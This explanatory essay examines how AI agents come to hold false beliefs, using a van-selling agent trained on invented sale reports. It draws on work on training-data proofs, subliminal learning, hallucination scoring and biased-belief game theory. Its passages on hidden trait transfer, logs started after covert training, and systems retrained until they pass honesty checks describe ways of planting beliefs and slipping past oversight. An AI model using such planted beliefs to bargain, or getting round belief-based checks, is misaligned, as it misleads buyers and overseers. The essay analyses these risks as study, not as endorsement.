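A transcript can also begin too late. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, describes a developer that trains first on a private dataset and then on the approved one. Every recorded step would pass inspection, because the private training happened before the record began and its effects were already in the starting weights. The van firm could plant the $10,000 belief in the same way and start its official log afterward. The buyer would have to check the starting weights too, for instance by matching them to a public model.

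Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a checker of what data produced a set of weights. In one of their methods, the developer commits to its random seed in advance, in a way the checker can verify. Another tests whether a particular document was part of training, using the fact that models temporarily fit the data they have just trained on unusually well. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on earlier proof-of-learning schemes.

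By 2026 these proofs still involved a trade-off between how much they establish and how much computation they need. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), statistical checks can usually establish only that a developer used a given piece of data. Cryptographic proofs certify the training process itself, but they need a lot of computation, and some work only for tiny models. Many of them are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as substantially harder than proving inference (that a model produced a given output), because training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and takes vastly more computation. It also describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training. Auditors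 can later request the result of a chosen calculation on the hidden data. The van buyer might use such a system to ask how many of the sale reports match entries in an official vehicle register.

A suspicious buyer wants to show that the agent was trained on invented reports, while an honest seller wants to show that it wasn't, which statistical checks usually can't establish. *Training Witnesses* claims a method, with formal guarantees, that can also show that a developer did not use particular data. Even if the method works at scale, it only proves which documents the agent was trained on, and someone still has to find out whether they were accurate.

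### Harmless-looking data

Reading every training document may not reveal what a model learned from them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the setup and repeat much of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, so someone inspecting the complete data file would see only numbers. Then they finetune a "student" model on this data without giving it the instruction about cats. When they ask for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names the cat far more often than before.

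Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It depends on LoRA, a form of finetuning that saves compute by learning a small correction to the original weights instead of changing them. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. The students picked up a preference for cats best at rank 8 and for eagles best at rank 64, and the effect faded when the rank was much higher or lower. It disappeared when the researchers finetuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the context. One student trained with Qwen's standard instructions named the wolf 50.4% of the time when those instructions were present and 12.9% of the time when there were none. Before the finetuning, the figure was 8.9%.

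These results make it less likely that a firm would pass on a trait this way by accident. They don't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its finetuning service works. The trait in these experiments was a liking, and using number sequences to teach an agent that vans sell for $10,000 would mean passing on something much more specific.

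In this case, inspecting the model was more informative than inspecting the file. Minder and colleagues examined a cat-loving model trained by Cloud and colleagues, and their agent identified its love of cats from the activation differences alone, before sending it any prompts.

### Scoring rules that reward a guess

A firm could train its agent only on accurate reports and still make it overconfident by the way it scored the agent's answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two sources, neither of which requires bad intent.

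The first is statistical. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but the usual scoring works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of its best guess expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt. Guessing is therefore always the better policy. Of ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t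 confident, and taking off t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, so the 30% guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6, and the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

The van firm might make this mistake in a practice test on what rival dealers would pay. If "unknown" scores zero, the agent learns to name a figure, even if no one wants it to name a high one. The data file would look clean, and only the scoring rule would explain why the agent confidently answers $10,000.

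A guess made to score points isn't always a sincere distortion. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for the first author's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Answers that change like this fail the consistency test in Ren and colleagues' definition of a belief. If the van agent named $10,000 in one conversation and $9,200 in the next, its figures would reflect a habit of sounding sure rather than a belief. The scoring rule could still produce a sincere distortion if the agent later relied on its guesses, for example by writing them into its memory as facts.

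### History without motive

Inspecting an AI's current state and inspecting how its beliefs formed often involve the same measurements. One recording of the van agent's activations could feed a probe for whether it treats the $10,000 offer as true and another for roughly when it learned about such offers. The current state contains some evidence of its history, so a buyer can investigate how a belief formed without seeing any training files. But neither inspection can replace the other. A log of thousands of invented reports doesn't prove that the agent believes them, since planting a claim doesn't always produce a firm belief.

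Intent is harder to establish by either route. Three firms might train three agents on the same file of invented reports. One wrote the reports to get better prices, another bought them in good faith from a data supplier, and the third was testing how easily its agent would absorb bad information, much as Slocum and colleagues did with their own models. The weights, activations and signed training logs could be identical for all three. If the belief arose from a careless scoring rule, there may have been no intent at all. If the agent modified itself, the record would be different, perhaps an entry showing that it had loaded inflated reports into its own memory. That entry alone wouldn't show whether the agent did so to bargain harder or because it thought the reports were accurate.

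To tell the firms apart, the buyer would need evidence of what the people involved knew, such as the instructions given to the report writers or an email showing that the sales manager had already heard the dealer's $8,000 offer.

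## When a false belief is meant to persuade

When the van agent's belief works by persuasion, the agent earns extra money only if the buyer treats that belief as evidence about the market. Biologists and psychologists have studied a similar effect in people, who may persuade others more easily when they sincerely believe something false.

### Fooling oneself to fool others

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others (Scientific American, *Living a Lie*). A liar may fidget, speak in a higher voice or become vague. Someone who believes the falsehood has no lie to hide, so they show none of these signs. If this makes people more convincing, natural selection could favor self-deception even though false beliefs also lead to mistakes.

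Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, added other advantages of self-deception. A sincere speaker avoids the mental effort of lying. An audience that discovers the falsehood may also punish a sincere speaker less than a liar. And people who overrate themselves display unwarranted confidence, which brings social benefits.

Self-deception is puzzling because one person is both the deceiver and the deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that parts of the mind can work separately, as conscious and unconscious memory do. The puzzle mostly disappears for an AI that someone else has trained, because the firm can know about the $8,000 while its agent believes in the $10,000, but it returns if the agent plants the belief in itself.

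The van agent would have much the same advantages. It would pass tests for lies, and it would have less to keep track of than a bluffing agent, which has to use $8,000 with its employer and $10,000 with the buyer. A buyer who learned that the figure was wrong might also forgive it as an honest error, but probably not if the firm had invented the sale reports.

### What a belief is worth as evidence

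Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that someone else would pay $10,000 for the van. Some firms train their agents by an honest process, such as showing them all recent sales. An agent trained this way believes in the offer 90% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Other firms use a distorting process, which produces the belief 95% of the time if the offer is real and 85% of the time if it isn't.

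Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the claim is true once the buyer has found the belief:

P(true | belief) = P(belief | true) × P(true) / [P(belief | true) × P(true) + P(belief | false) × P(false)]

If the buyer knows the process was honest, this is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If the buyer knows the process was distorting, it is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.425), or about 0.53, barely above the starting point.

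A buyer who sees only the belief has to allow for both an honest and a distorted process. If half of all such agents come from each, an agent will hold the belief 92.5% of the time when the offer is real and 52.5% of the time when it isn't. The probability that the offer is real is then 0.4625 / (0.4625 + 0.2625), or about 0.64. Because distorted agents hold the belief more often than honest ones, finding it also raises the chance that the agent is distorted from 50% to 62%. The formation record would change the probability that the offer is real to 0.82 if the agent is honest or 0.53 if it is distorted.

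A belief's strength as evidence depends on how much more often the process produces it when the claim is true than when it is false. The honest process produces it 4.5 times as often when the claim is true, and the distorting process only 1.1 times as often. If invented reports would convince the agent either way, the belief is equally likely in both cases and is no evidence for the claim. Both kinds of agent are sincere, but sincerity is not part of the formula.

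A distorted agent can still be informative when its belief goes against the distortion. Suppose an agent that has been through the distorting process believes that nobody would pay $10,000. Such agents form this belief 5% of the time when the offer is real and 15% of the time when it isn't, so the buyer's estimate that the offer is real should fall from 50% to 25%. If the agent had instead believed that someone would pay, as expected, the estimate would have risen by only three points.

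The buyer can also use the record to check whether several agents' beliefs count separately. If two agents learned honestly from separate sets of sales and both believe in the offer, the estimate rises to 95%. If they learned from the same file, or one is a copy of the other, the second agent's belief adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 82%.

### AIs that believe they are safe

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks applies Trivers's idea to AI. He supposes that researchers can reliably read an AI's internal beliefs and make it report them. Overseers could then get honest answers about the AI's plans, but he argues that this would not be enough. An AI that honestly believed a dangerous plan was safe would report no danger, and its controllers would be unlikely to stop it. He thinks competition may produce AIs that seem, even to themselves, more benevolent than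 they are.

The same arithmetic shows when a check on beliefs works and when it fails. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate systems, 50 of them safe, and tests whether each believes it is safe. If the systems formed their beliefs by the honest process, 45 of the safe ones and 10 of the unsafe ones believe they are safe. The developer keeps only these 55, of which 45, or 82%, are safe.

Suppose the developer instead retrains the 45 systems that failed until they believe they are safe, without changing how they would behave. All 100 now pass, but only half are safe. An overseer who examined one system from either batch would find the same sincere belief. To judge how strongly that belief indicates safety, the overseer would need to know how many systems had failed and what the developer had done with them.

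Competition can also undermine strict screening. Suppose the 10 unsafe survivors earn more, so the developer doubles their number in each generation and keeps the number of safe ones constant. After three generations there are 80 unsafe systems and 45 safe ones. Only 36% are now safe, although every system would pass the check.

These figures assume that unsafe systems earn more and that their false belief survives copying. Hendrycks argues for this by analogy with human evolution and presents it as a possibility. The honesty check he discusses covers only present beliefs, so inspecting training history might catch what it misses. But he also warns that evolutionary pressure may subvert any internal safeguard, which would include inspecting how beliefs formed. Developers might end up keeping systems whose distortions don't show in the training record.

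Hendrycks therefore suggests further safeguards. One is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions. Because it evaluates the actions themselves, it could stop a dangerous plan that the agent believed was safe, unless the module made the same mistake. He also suggests using neural networks to search other networks for undesirable functions. He calls internal safeguards necessary but insufficient, and wants outside institutions as well.

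### Experiments on people

Two economists tested Trivers's hypothesis in two experiments with a total of 688 participants at a laboratory in Munich. In the main one, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing others in a short interview that they had scored well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and the payment rules rewarded accurate estimates.

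The contestants put their chances at 62.0% on average, while those who had not heard about the prize put theirs at 57.8%. The true average has to be 50%. The difference between the groups is small and only just statistically significant, and it is not significant without one unusually pessimistic participant in the comparison group. A follow-up experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, which makes the result more credible.

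The researchers then tested whether confidence persuades. They showed each contestant a colored ball as a hint about the result. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing the encouraging color, and the others had a 25% chance. Luck therefore made some contestants more or less confident, which let the researchers separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. The other participants acted as employers and earned money for judging the contestants accurately. Each contestant told them a single sentence giving a percentage chance of being in the top two. When a contestant's private confidence rose by one percentage point, the employers' estimate rose by about 0.32 points. About half of this came through the number the contestant stated, and the rest through other cues.

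The employers had received instructions for the interviews and could easily guess that contestants wanted a high rating. But they did not know which ball a contestant had seen, so they knew nothing about how each contestant had formed a belief. All the contestants had the same incentive, so an employer who marked everyone down equally for it would still have ranked the more confident ones higher.

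The ball was right 75% of the time, so employers had some reason to trust the confidence it produced. Hearing about the prize raised confidence by another 4.2 points, but that increase contained no information about the test. The researchers did not directly measure how much it persuaded employers. If it was as persuasive per point as the confidence from the ball, it would have raised employers' estimate by only 4.2 × 0.32, or about 1.3 points.

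In a third of the sessions, the employers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies. The results suggest that these employers ignored confidence and recognized real ability, but the researchers don't trust this finding. By chance, very few contestants in these sessions saw a misleading ball, which made confidence hard to separate from ability. The finding would also be surprising, since the tutorial taught employers to notice lies, and an overconfident contestant isn't lying.

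In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) studied how people form convenient beliefs. According to Scientific American, they asked 306 online participants to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark and offered a bonus for effectiveness. Some had to make him likable, some unlikable, and the others wrote whatever they thought. Before writing, participants watched a series of short videos about Mark and could stop after any of them. Some saw good deeds first, such as returning a wallet, and then bad ones, such as punching a friend. Others saw the bad ones first.

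Participants who had to make Mark likable stopped sooner when the good videos came first. They then thought better of Mark themselves, and other participants rated their essays as more convincing. People who had to make him unlikable showed the opposite pattern. Scientific American's account doesn't mention the readers learning about the writers' bonuses or which videos they had skipped. The experiment therefore supports Trivers's explanation of how people persuade, but it doesn't test an audience that inspects how a belief was formed.

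An inspector who checked the videos one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the distortion came from when the writer stopped watching. The van agent could acquire a false belief in the same way. Suppose each sale report is equally likely to show a high or a low price, and the agent may read up to five. If it always reads all five, it ends up with mostly high ones half the time. If it stops as soon as the high reports outnumber the low ones, that happens 69% of the time, even though none of the reports is false. The inspector would need to see the agent's stopping rule as well as the reports.

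Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, studied 73 students in 12 tutorial groups at two London universities. After their first tutorial, the students predicted the grade and rank that they and each of their classmates would get on the next assignment, and earned £1 for each exactly correct prediction. Nearly all had met their classmates only since starting university three weeks earlier. Students who rated themselves higher also received higher ratings from their classmates, whatever their actual grade. The correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

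Six weeks later the link was still there, at 0.40 and 0.47. Getting to know one another better had cut the classmates' typical error in predicting a grade from 1.9 grades to 1.3, but they still favored confident people.

Nobody in this study earned anything by impressing the others, so there was no hidden incentive for the audience to discover. Lamba and Nityananda call the gap between a student's predicted and actual grade self-deception, but a new student could easily mispredict a grade by honest mistake. The results show that people follow others' self-confidence when they know little else, but not that anyone became overconfident in order to persuade.

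In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) paid some participants for accurate beliefs about their performance on a test and others for convincing a group that they had done well. They also varied how much participants could find out about their results. According to Soldà's (2020) summary, people overestimated themselves more when they expected to persuade others, searched for information in ways likely to bring good news, and became more persuasive as their confidence rose. These comparisons between kinds of speaker leave open whether the group would have believed the speakers less if it had known what made them confident.

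### Audiences that know the motive

Ederer and Fehr, in *Deception and Incentives*, studied a case closer to disclosure. In their experiment, a principal ran a tournament and told competitors how much their performance differed. The principal stood to gain by understating the difference, so in standard economic theory, rational competitors should ignore this feedback. Many principals did understate the difference, but many also seemed reluctant to lie, so the feedback still contained some information. Competitors responded to it, but discounted it.

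The competitors were in a similar position to the buyer who arrives at 0.64. They faced a mixture of honest and dishonest sources and couldn't tell which kind they had. But the principals knew the truth, so the experiment concerns lies. A competitor could have avoided being deceived by learning what the principal really believed. The same knowledge would not help the van buyer, because the seller believes its own figure.

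In Scientific American, William von Hippel similarly advises people to think about what might be motivating anyone who tries to convince them of something. That person may be sincere and still mistaken. Considering motives is a rough way to inspect how a belief was formed, since it relies on a guess about incentives rather than a record.

Researchers could test this directly by changing the Munich experiment. Half the contestants would hear about the prize before estimating their scores, and half afterward. One group of employers would interview them as before, while another would also learn which contestants had heard about the prize early. If the informed employers reasoned by Bayes' rule, they would discount the early group's extra confidence and rate both halves alike on average. If they still gave the early group higher ratings, knowing where a belief came from would not be enough to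 protect human audiences. Software acting as a buyer might apply the discount more consistently, but that would need a separate test.

### Credibility and cost

In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that von Hippel and Trivers neglect credibility. They draw on signaling theory in biology, in which a sender exaggerates its qualities and a receiver learns to discount the exaggeration. When the receiver discounts it correctly, the exaggeration achieves nothing, yet senders can't stop, because anyone who fails to send the expected signal looks worse than everyone else.

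McKay and colleagues focus mainly on signals that people send to themselves, but the same problem could arise among van sellers. Suppose buyers learn that firms routinely train their agents to overrate their alternatives by $2,000. If an agent believed its alternative was worth $10,000, a buyer would assume it was worth $8,000, and the inflated belief would gain nothing. But if an accurate agent believed its alternative was worth $8,000, the buyer would assume $6,000, so honest firms would come under pressure to inflate too. Formation inspection could relieve this pressure, because a firm with an accurate agent could prove it by opening its records.

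McKay and colleagues also expect audiences to discount flattering claims more than unflattering ones, because a speaker has no obvious ulterior motive for making the unflattering ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a distorted agent's unwelcome belief influenced the buyer much more than its convenient one.

They also propose a different explanation, that people may deceive themselves to avoid the unpleasant knowledge that they are being dishonest, with success at deceiving others as a side benefit. The follow-up experiment in Munich tested for a wish to reduce guilt about lying and found no evidence of it, but found suggestive evidence that participants wanted to be persuasive.

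People can deceive well without deceiving themselves. McKay and colleagues note that some people full of self-doubt still manage to look confident. In *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) had participants lie to each other in groups and compared their success with several personality measures, including self-deception. They did not find that better liars were more self-deceptive. This is weak evidence against Trivers, because the participants knew they were lying, while he predicts an advantage for people who don't know they are saying something false. It does suggest that a general tendency to self-deception does little to help people lie deliberately.

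The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The same article describes a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian high school boys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. The researchers suggest that intelligence may have mattered less to the boys than sports did. Neither kind of overconfidence improved their mental health or performance. These results give some support to Trivers, but none to the idea that overconfidence motivates people to do better.

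For an AI, the balance depends partly on how much the buyer can find out. Suppose the van firm's owner knows the truth and approves the final price, so the agent's belief affects the sale only by changing the buyer's opinion. The price still settles at a halfway point, now between the buyer's estimate of the firm's best alternative and $12,000. A buyer who thinks $8,000 and $10,000 equally likely estimates $9,000 and pays $10,500. Inspecting the agent's current state raises the buyer's probability of a $10,000 offer to 64% and the price to about $10,640. A buyer who also knows that the agent came from a distorting process raises the probability only to 53% and pays about $10,530.

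The false belief therefore earns the firm about $140 from the first buyer and $30 from the second. If the belief also costs the firm $100 a sale, perhaps because the agent puts $10,000 in the cash forecast too, the firm profits from planting it only when buyers can't see how it arose. An honest firm whose agent believes in the offer would do better with the second kind of buyer, who would pay $10,820.

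### Whether a bad origin refutes a belief

In philosophy, a "debunking argument" explains a belief by causes unrelated to its truth and concludes that nobody should rely on that belief. Philosophers disagree about how much such arguments can establish.

A belief's cause discredits it when that cause would have produced the belief even if the claim had been false. Some object that every belief has causes, so pointing to them can't discredit any belief in particular. But the Bayesian example suggests that only some causes are discrediting, since honest training caused the agent's belief and that belief still raised the buyer's estimate to 82%.

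It can be hard to know this without already knowing something about the truth. The van's buyer can compare the sale reports with official records or phone a few dealers, but someone who wants to debunk a basic moral principle has no such records to check. Mathematics has a further problem, because it isn't clear what a person would have believed if two and two had not made four. Debunking a belief by its origin is therefore more secure for claims about prices, events or test scores than for basic moral principles or mathematics.

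A belief that was formed badly can later gain better support. Suppose an agent trained on invented reports later receives a dealer's written offer of $10,000. The offer is good evidence, and the buyer can ask to see it. The buyer could also check whether the agent's belief now depends on the offer. If the agent went on expecting $10,000 after the dealer withdrew the offer, the belief would still rest on the invented reports.

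Learning that a belief has a bad origin removes a reason to accept it but doesn't show that it is false. Concluding from the invented reports that nobody would pay $10,000 would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A buyer the firm has never heard of could be willing to pay that price.

The firm's decision to plant the belief may still count against the claim. If firms without a real offer plant such beliefs twice as often as firms with one, learning that this firm did so should lower the buyer's estimate that the offer is real from 50% to about 33%. If a careless data supplier had mixed the invented reports into the training data without the firm's knowledge, the estimate would stay at 50%, because the firm's motives would have played no part.

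## When a false belief works as a commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up some options. One of his examples is a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. Going above that price would mean losing the bet, so a seller who knows about it must either accept the price or lose the sale. The seller adapts because the bet has changed what the buyer will do, even though it hasn't convinced anyone that the house is worth less.

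A false belief can replace the bet, as the van agent's does when it makes the agent turn down $9,500. Schelling's buyer can show the seller the contract and admit that he signed it to get a lower price, and the contract binds him just as firmly. A firm that planted a false belief in its agent might be able to be equally open about its motives.

### A model of useful false beliefs

In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) study two-player games in which each player may be wrong about what the other is doing. They work out when false beliefs can last because they benefit the players who hold them. Overconfidence, for example, can deter competitors, and a belief that no evidence would change can make a threat credible.

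Each player has a *biased-belief function*, ψ. When the opponent does t, the player believes the opponent is doing ψ(t). An accurate player has ψ(t) = t for every t. A "blind" player believes the same thing whatever the opponent does, so its ψ is constant.

These functions create a *biased game*. A player actually earns π(s, t) from doing s when the opponent does t, but a biased player chooses s as if it would earn π(s, ψ(t)). The biased game is in equilibrium when each player's action is a best reply to what it believes the other is doing, meaning the action that would earn it the most if the belief were true.

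A *biased-belief equilibrium* also requires that neither player could raise its real payoff by having a different belief function, once both players had adjusted their actions to the change. Because the adjusted game may settle in several ways, Heller and Winter define a weak and a strong version of this requirement. Under the weak version, which rules out very little in many games, a change of belief must not raise the player's real payoff in at least one of the ways the game could settle. Under the strong version, it must not do so in any of them, and a player's belief may never move in the opposite direction to the opponent's real behavior. Their main version lies between the two.

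According to Heller and Winter, a false belief can benefit its holder only if the holder is committed to acting on it and the other player gives its best reply to that behavior. People can commit themselves to a belief by reading only slanted news or by following an ideology, and these habits also give others some evidence that they hold the belief. An AI might similarly be committed to a belief once its training is finished, and inspection might provide the evidence that it holds the belief.

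The players in Heller and Winter's model have false beliefs about each other, so the proofs don't directly cover the van sale, where the agent's false belief is about other buyers. The reasoning still carries over as long as that belief fixes the lowest price the agent will take and the buyer responds to that price.

### Two firms in one market

Their clearest example is Cournot competition, a standard model in economics. Two firms make the same product, and each chooses how much to make. The more they make between them, the lower the price. If a firm makes s and its rival makes t, each unit sells for 1 − s − t. Production costs nothing, so the firm earns

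s(1 − s − t)

For any given t, the firm's profit is highest when s = (1 − t) / 2. If both firms have accurate beliefs, each must be choosing its best reply to the other's output, which happens only when both produce 1/3. The price is then 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9.

If Firm A instead has the blind belief that Firm B produces nothing, it produces the monopoly output of 1/2. Firm B correctly expects this and cuts its output to 1/4. Firm A earns 1/8, which is 12.5% more than it earned with accurate beliefs, and Firm B earns 1/16.

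Firm A's gain depends on Firm B's response. If Firm B doesn't notice the change and keeps producing 1/3, the price falls to 1/6 and both firms earn less than they did with accurate beliefs. If each firm believes the other produces nothing, they produce so much that the price falls to zero.

| Beliefs | Output of A and B | Payoffs of A and B | Source of the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/9 and 1/9 | Heller and Winter |
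| A believes B makes nothing, and B adapts | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/8 and 1/16 | Heller and Winter |
| A believes B makes nothing, and B doesn't notice | 1/2 and 1/3 | 1/12 and 1/18 | Arithmetic from the formula |
| Each believes the other makes nothing | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 | Arithmetic from the formula |

Firm A's false belief is about Firm B's own output, so Firm B is the one party that could never come to share it. The commitment therefore does not work by persuading Firm B that the belief is true.

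No other belief would serve Firm A better. If Firm A makes s and Firm B always gives its best reply, (1 − s) / 2, then Firm A earns s(1 − s) / 2, which is highest at s = 1/2. Firm B can't gain from a bias of its own, because Firm A will make 1/2 whatever Firm B does. The pair of beliefs therefore passes even the strong test. Heller and Winter prove that every game in their framework has an equilibrium of this kind, in which one player is stubborn and the other is accurate and flexible. The stubborn player does as well as it would if it moved first and the other responded.

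If both firms have accurate beliefs, either could gain by switching to the false one. If both are stubborn, they earn nothing, and either could earn 1/16 by switching to accurate beliefs and producing 1/4. Each owner therefore wants its own firm to be the stubborn one, provided that the other isn't. If the owners had to pick between these two beliefs without seeing each other's choice, one stable outcome would be for each to plant the false belief with a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. Each would then earn about 0.102 on average, against 0.111 if neither could plant a belief.

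Milder biases can also leave both firms worse off. If each firm produces 0.4 but believes that the other produces only 0.2, each is choosing its best reply given that belief, and each earns 0.08. Under Heller and Winter's conditions, an outcome like this can be stable.

Expecting its rival to make 1/3, and ignoring any sign to the contrary, protects a firm even when that belief is false. If both firms do this, each keeps earning 1/9 and neither gains by becoming stubborn. In this game, a firm that watches its rival closely and always adapts is the easiest to exploit.

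### When everyone knows who planted the belief

Heller and Winter show that the same equilibria arise when someone chooses the biases on purpose. In their game, two owners, who have accurate beliefs and care about real profits, each have an agent who acts for them. First, each owner simultaneously chooses a biased belief for their agent. Then each agent sees both biases and plays its best reply to what it believes the other agent is doing.

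They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's choice is the best one available at each stage, even after unexpected moves. They prove that a pair of beliefs and actions is a weak biased-belief equilibrium exactly when it can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this two-stage game. With some extra conditions, the same is true of their main and strong versions, so the result covers the Cournot example.

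Firm A's owner knows that Firm B makes something, but trains its agent to believe that Firm B makes nothing. Firm B's agent can see this belief, and Firm B's owner can work out why Firm A's owner chose it. Firm B still faces a rival that will make 1/2. It earns 1/16 by cutting its output to 1/4, 1/18 by staying at 1/3, and nothing by making 1/2 in retaliation. Firm A therefore keeps its advantage even though both owners know that the belief is false and that Firm A's owner planted it for gain.

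The van sale works the same way if the agent has the final say on price. Discovering the invented sale reports doesn't lower the price the agent will accept, so the firm keeps its extra $1,000. When the firm relied on persuasion, the same discovery eliminated most of its gain.

A firm that hopes to persuade the buyer wants to hide the invented reports, while a firm that relies on commitment wants the buyer to know how firmly the agent holds the belief. Firm A lost money when its rival failed to notice this, so a firm relying on commitment might publish its training record as proof. A seller that willingly shows how it planted a false belief is probably not trying to make the buyer accept the claim.

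The equivalence is a mathematical result about players who care only about their payoffs in one game. The two firms' owners choose their agents' biases at the same time, so Firm B's owner can't respond to Firm A's choice. Nobody in the model can correct Firm A's agent, and nobody refuses to adapt out of anger or to discourage the next firm from trying the same thing. Heller and Winter also find that their results hold if players usually, but not always, notice a rival's bias. They show that the deliberate origin of a belief does not destroy the advantage by itself. Something else has to change, such as the other side's ability to undo the belief or its willingness to adapt.

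### When nobody chose the belief

Heller and Winter prefer a different account of where the biases come from, in which members of two large populations meet at random to play the game. Everyone in a population starts with the same bias, and occasionally a few members acquire a different one by accident or experiment. Their opponents can recognize these members and gradually learn to respond to them. New members copy the beliefs of existing ones, and are more likely to copy those who have earned more. Biases that increase earnings therefore spread, even if nobody knows that they have this effect.

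The strong version of their equilibrium matches a standard definition of evolutionary stability that economists had developed for preferences. Firm A ends up with the same belief and Firm B gives the same reply under either account.

The records would depend on how the belief arose, though. If an AI company trained many copies of Firm A's agent and kept the most profitable, an inspector might find only a scoring rule based on profit. If the owner planted the belief, the inspector might find a folder of invented market reports and an email asking for them. These findings would change whom Firm B blames, but it would still earn the most this round by producing 1/4.

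How a belief was formed might also affect what Firm B expects in future. An owner who planted one belief could plant another next month, while a bias that spread through selection would probably change more slowly. Firm B doesn't need a record of how the belief was formed to choose its output now, but it could use one to decide how far ahead to plan.

In the evolutionary account, opponents have to recognize the newcomers as a separate group and learn how they behave, but they don't need to know what the newcomers believe. A buyer who had dealt with a hundred copies of the van agent could likewise learn that they never accept less than $10,000. Inspection is more useful for a buyer who has no such experience and is making a single purchase.

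Heller and Winter suggest an experiment that could reveal a strategic bias without any records. Researchers would ask players to predict what their own opponent will do and what someone in the same role in another game will do. If players hold biased beliefs because the bias benefits them, they should be more accurate about the stranger. A buyer could similarly ask the van agent what a similar van from another firm would fetch. If the agent said $8,000 for the other firm's van and $10,000 for its own, the buyer would have reason to suspect that someone, or some selection process, had shaped the belief for the seller's gain. But the two vans could also differ in some way the buyer had missed.

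### Where false beliefs don't help, and where different ones do

A false belief can't commit a player whose best action never depends on what it believes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, which makes it a dominant action. A player will therefore defect even if it is wrong about what the other will do.

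Heller and Winter prove that if either player has a strictly dominant action, biased beliefs can't produce any outcome that accurate beliefs rule out. The van agent would be in this position if its firm required it to accept the best offer it had received by five o'clock. Its confidence about other buyers would then make no difference, and the buyer, knowing this, could offer slightly more than the dealer's $8,000.

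Biased beliefs also can't raise anyone's equilibrium payoff in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Either player can switch to accurate beliefs and secure its usual payoff, which leaves no more than usual for the other. This limit doesn't apply to the van sale, because both sides lose if the deal falls through.

A small change to the game can remove the limit on dominant actions. Heller and Winter take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 10 and a lone defector earns 11, and add an option to withdraw, which gives both players nothing. Each player mistakes the other's cooperation for withdrawal. Each then believes that every action will earn nothing, so cooperating seems as good as any other choice, and both can cooperate and earn 10. If one player defected, the other would see this correctly and defect too. This works in theory, but it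 depends on players choosing to cooperate when they think their choice makes no difference.

The kind of belief that benefits its holder also varies from game to game. In Cournot competition, a firm that expects little output from its rival produces more, which leads the rival to produce less. In games where one player's effort encourages the other's, optimism leads both players to put in more effort.

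Heller and Winter illustrate this with two partners who each choose an effort between 0 and 1. Each partner does best by putting in somewhat less than the other, say 80% as much. If both have accurate beliefs, they keep undercutting each other until neither does anything. If each instead overestimates the other's effort by a quarter, up to the maximum of 1, both can work at 0.8 while believing that the other is working at 1, and each earns 0.24 instead of zero. A newcomer with accurate beliefs who replaced one of them would put in only 0.64 and briefly earn 0.256. The other partner would then cut its effort to 0.64, the newcomer would cut again, and their efforts would shrink toward zero.

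In this case, it need not bother anyone that the false beliefs were planted deliberately, because both partners gain from them. Either partner might be glad to learn that the other's maker had planted its false beliefs.

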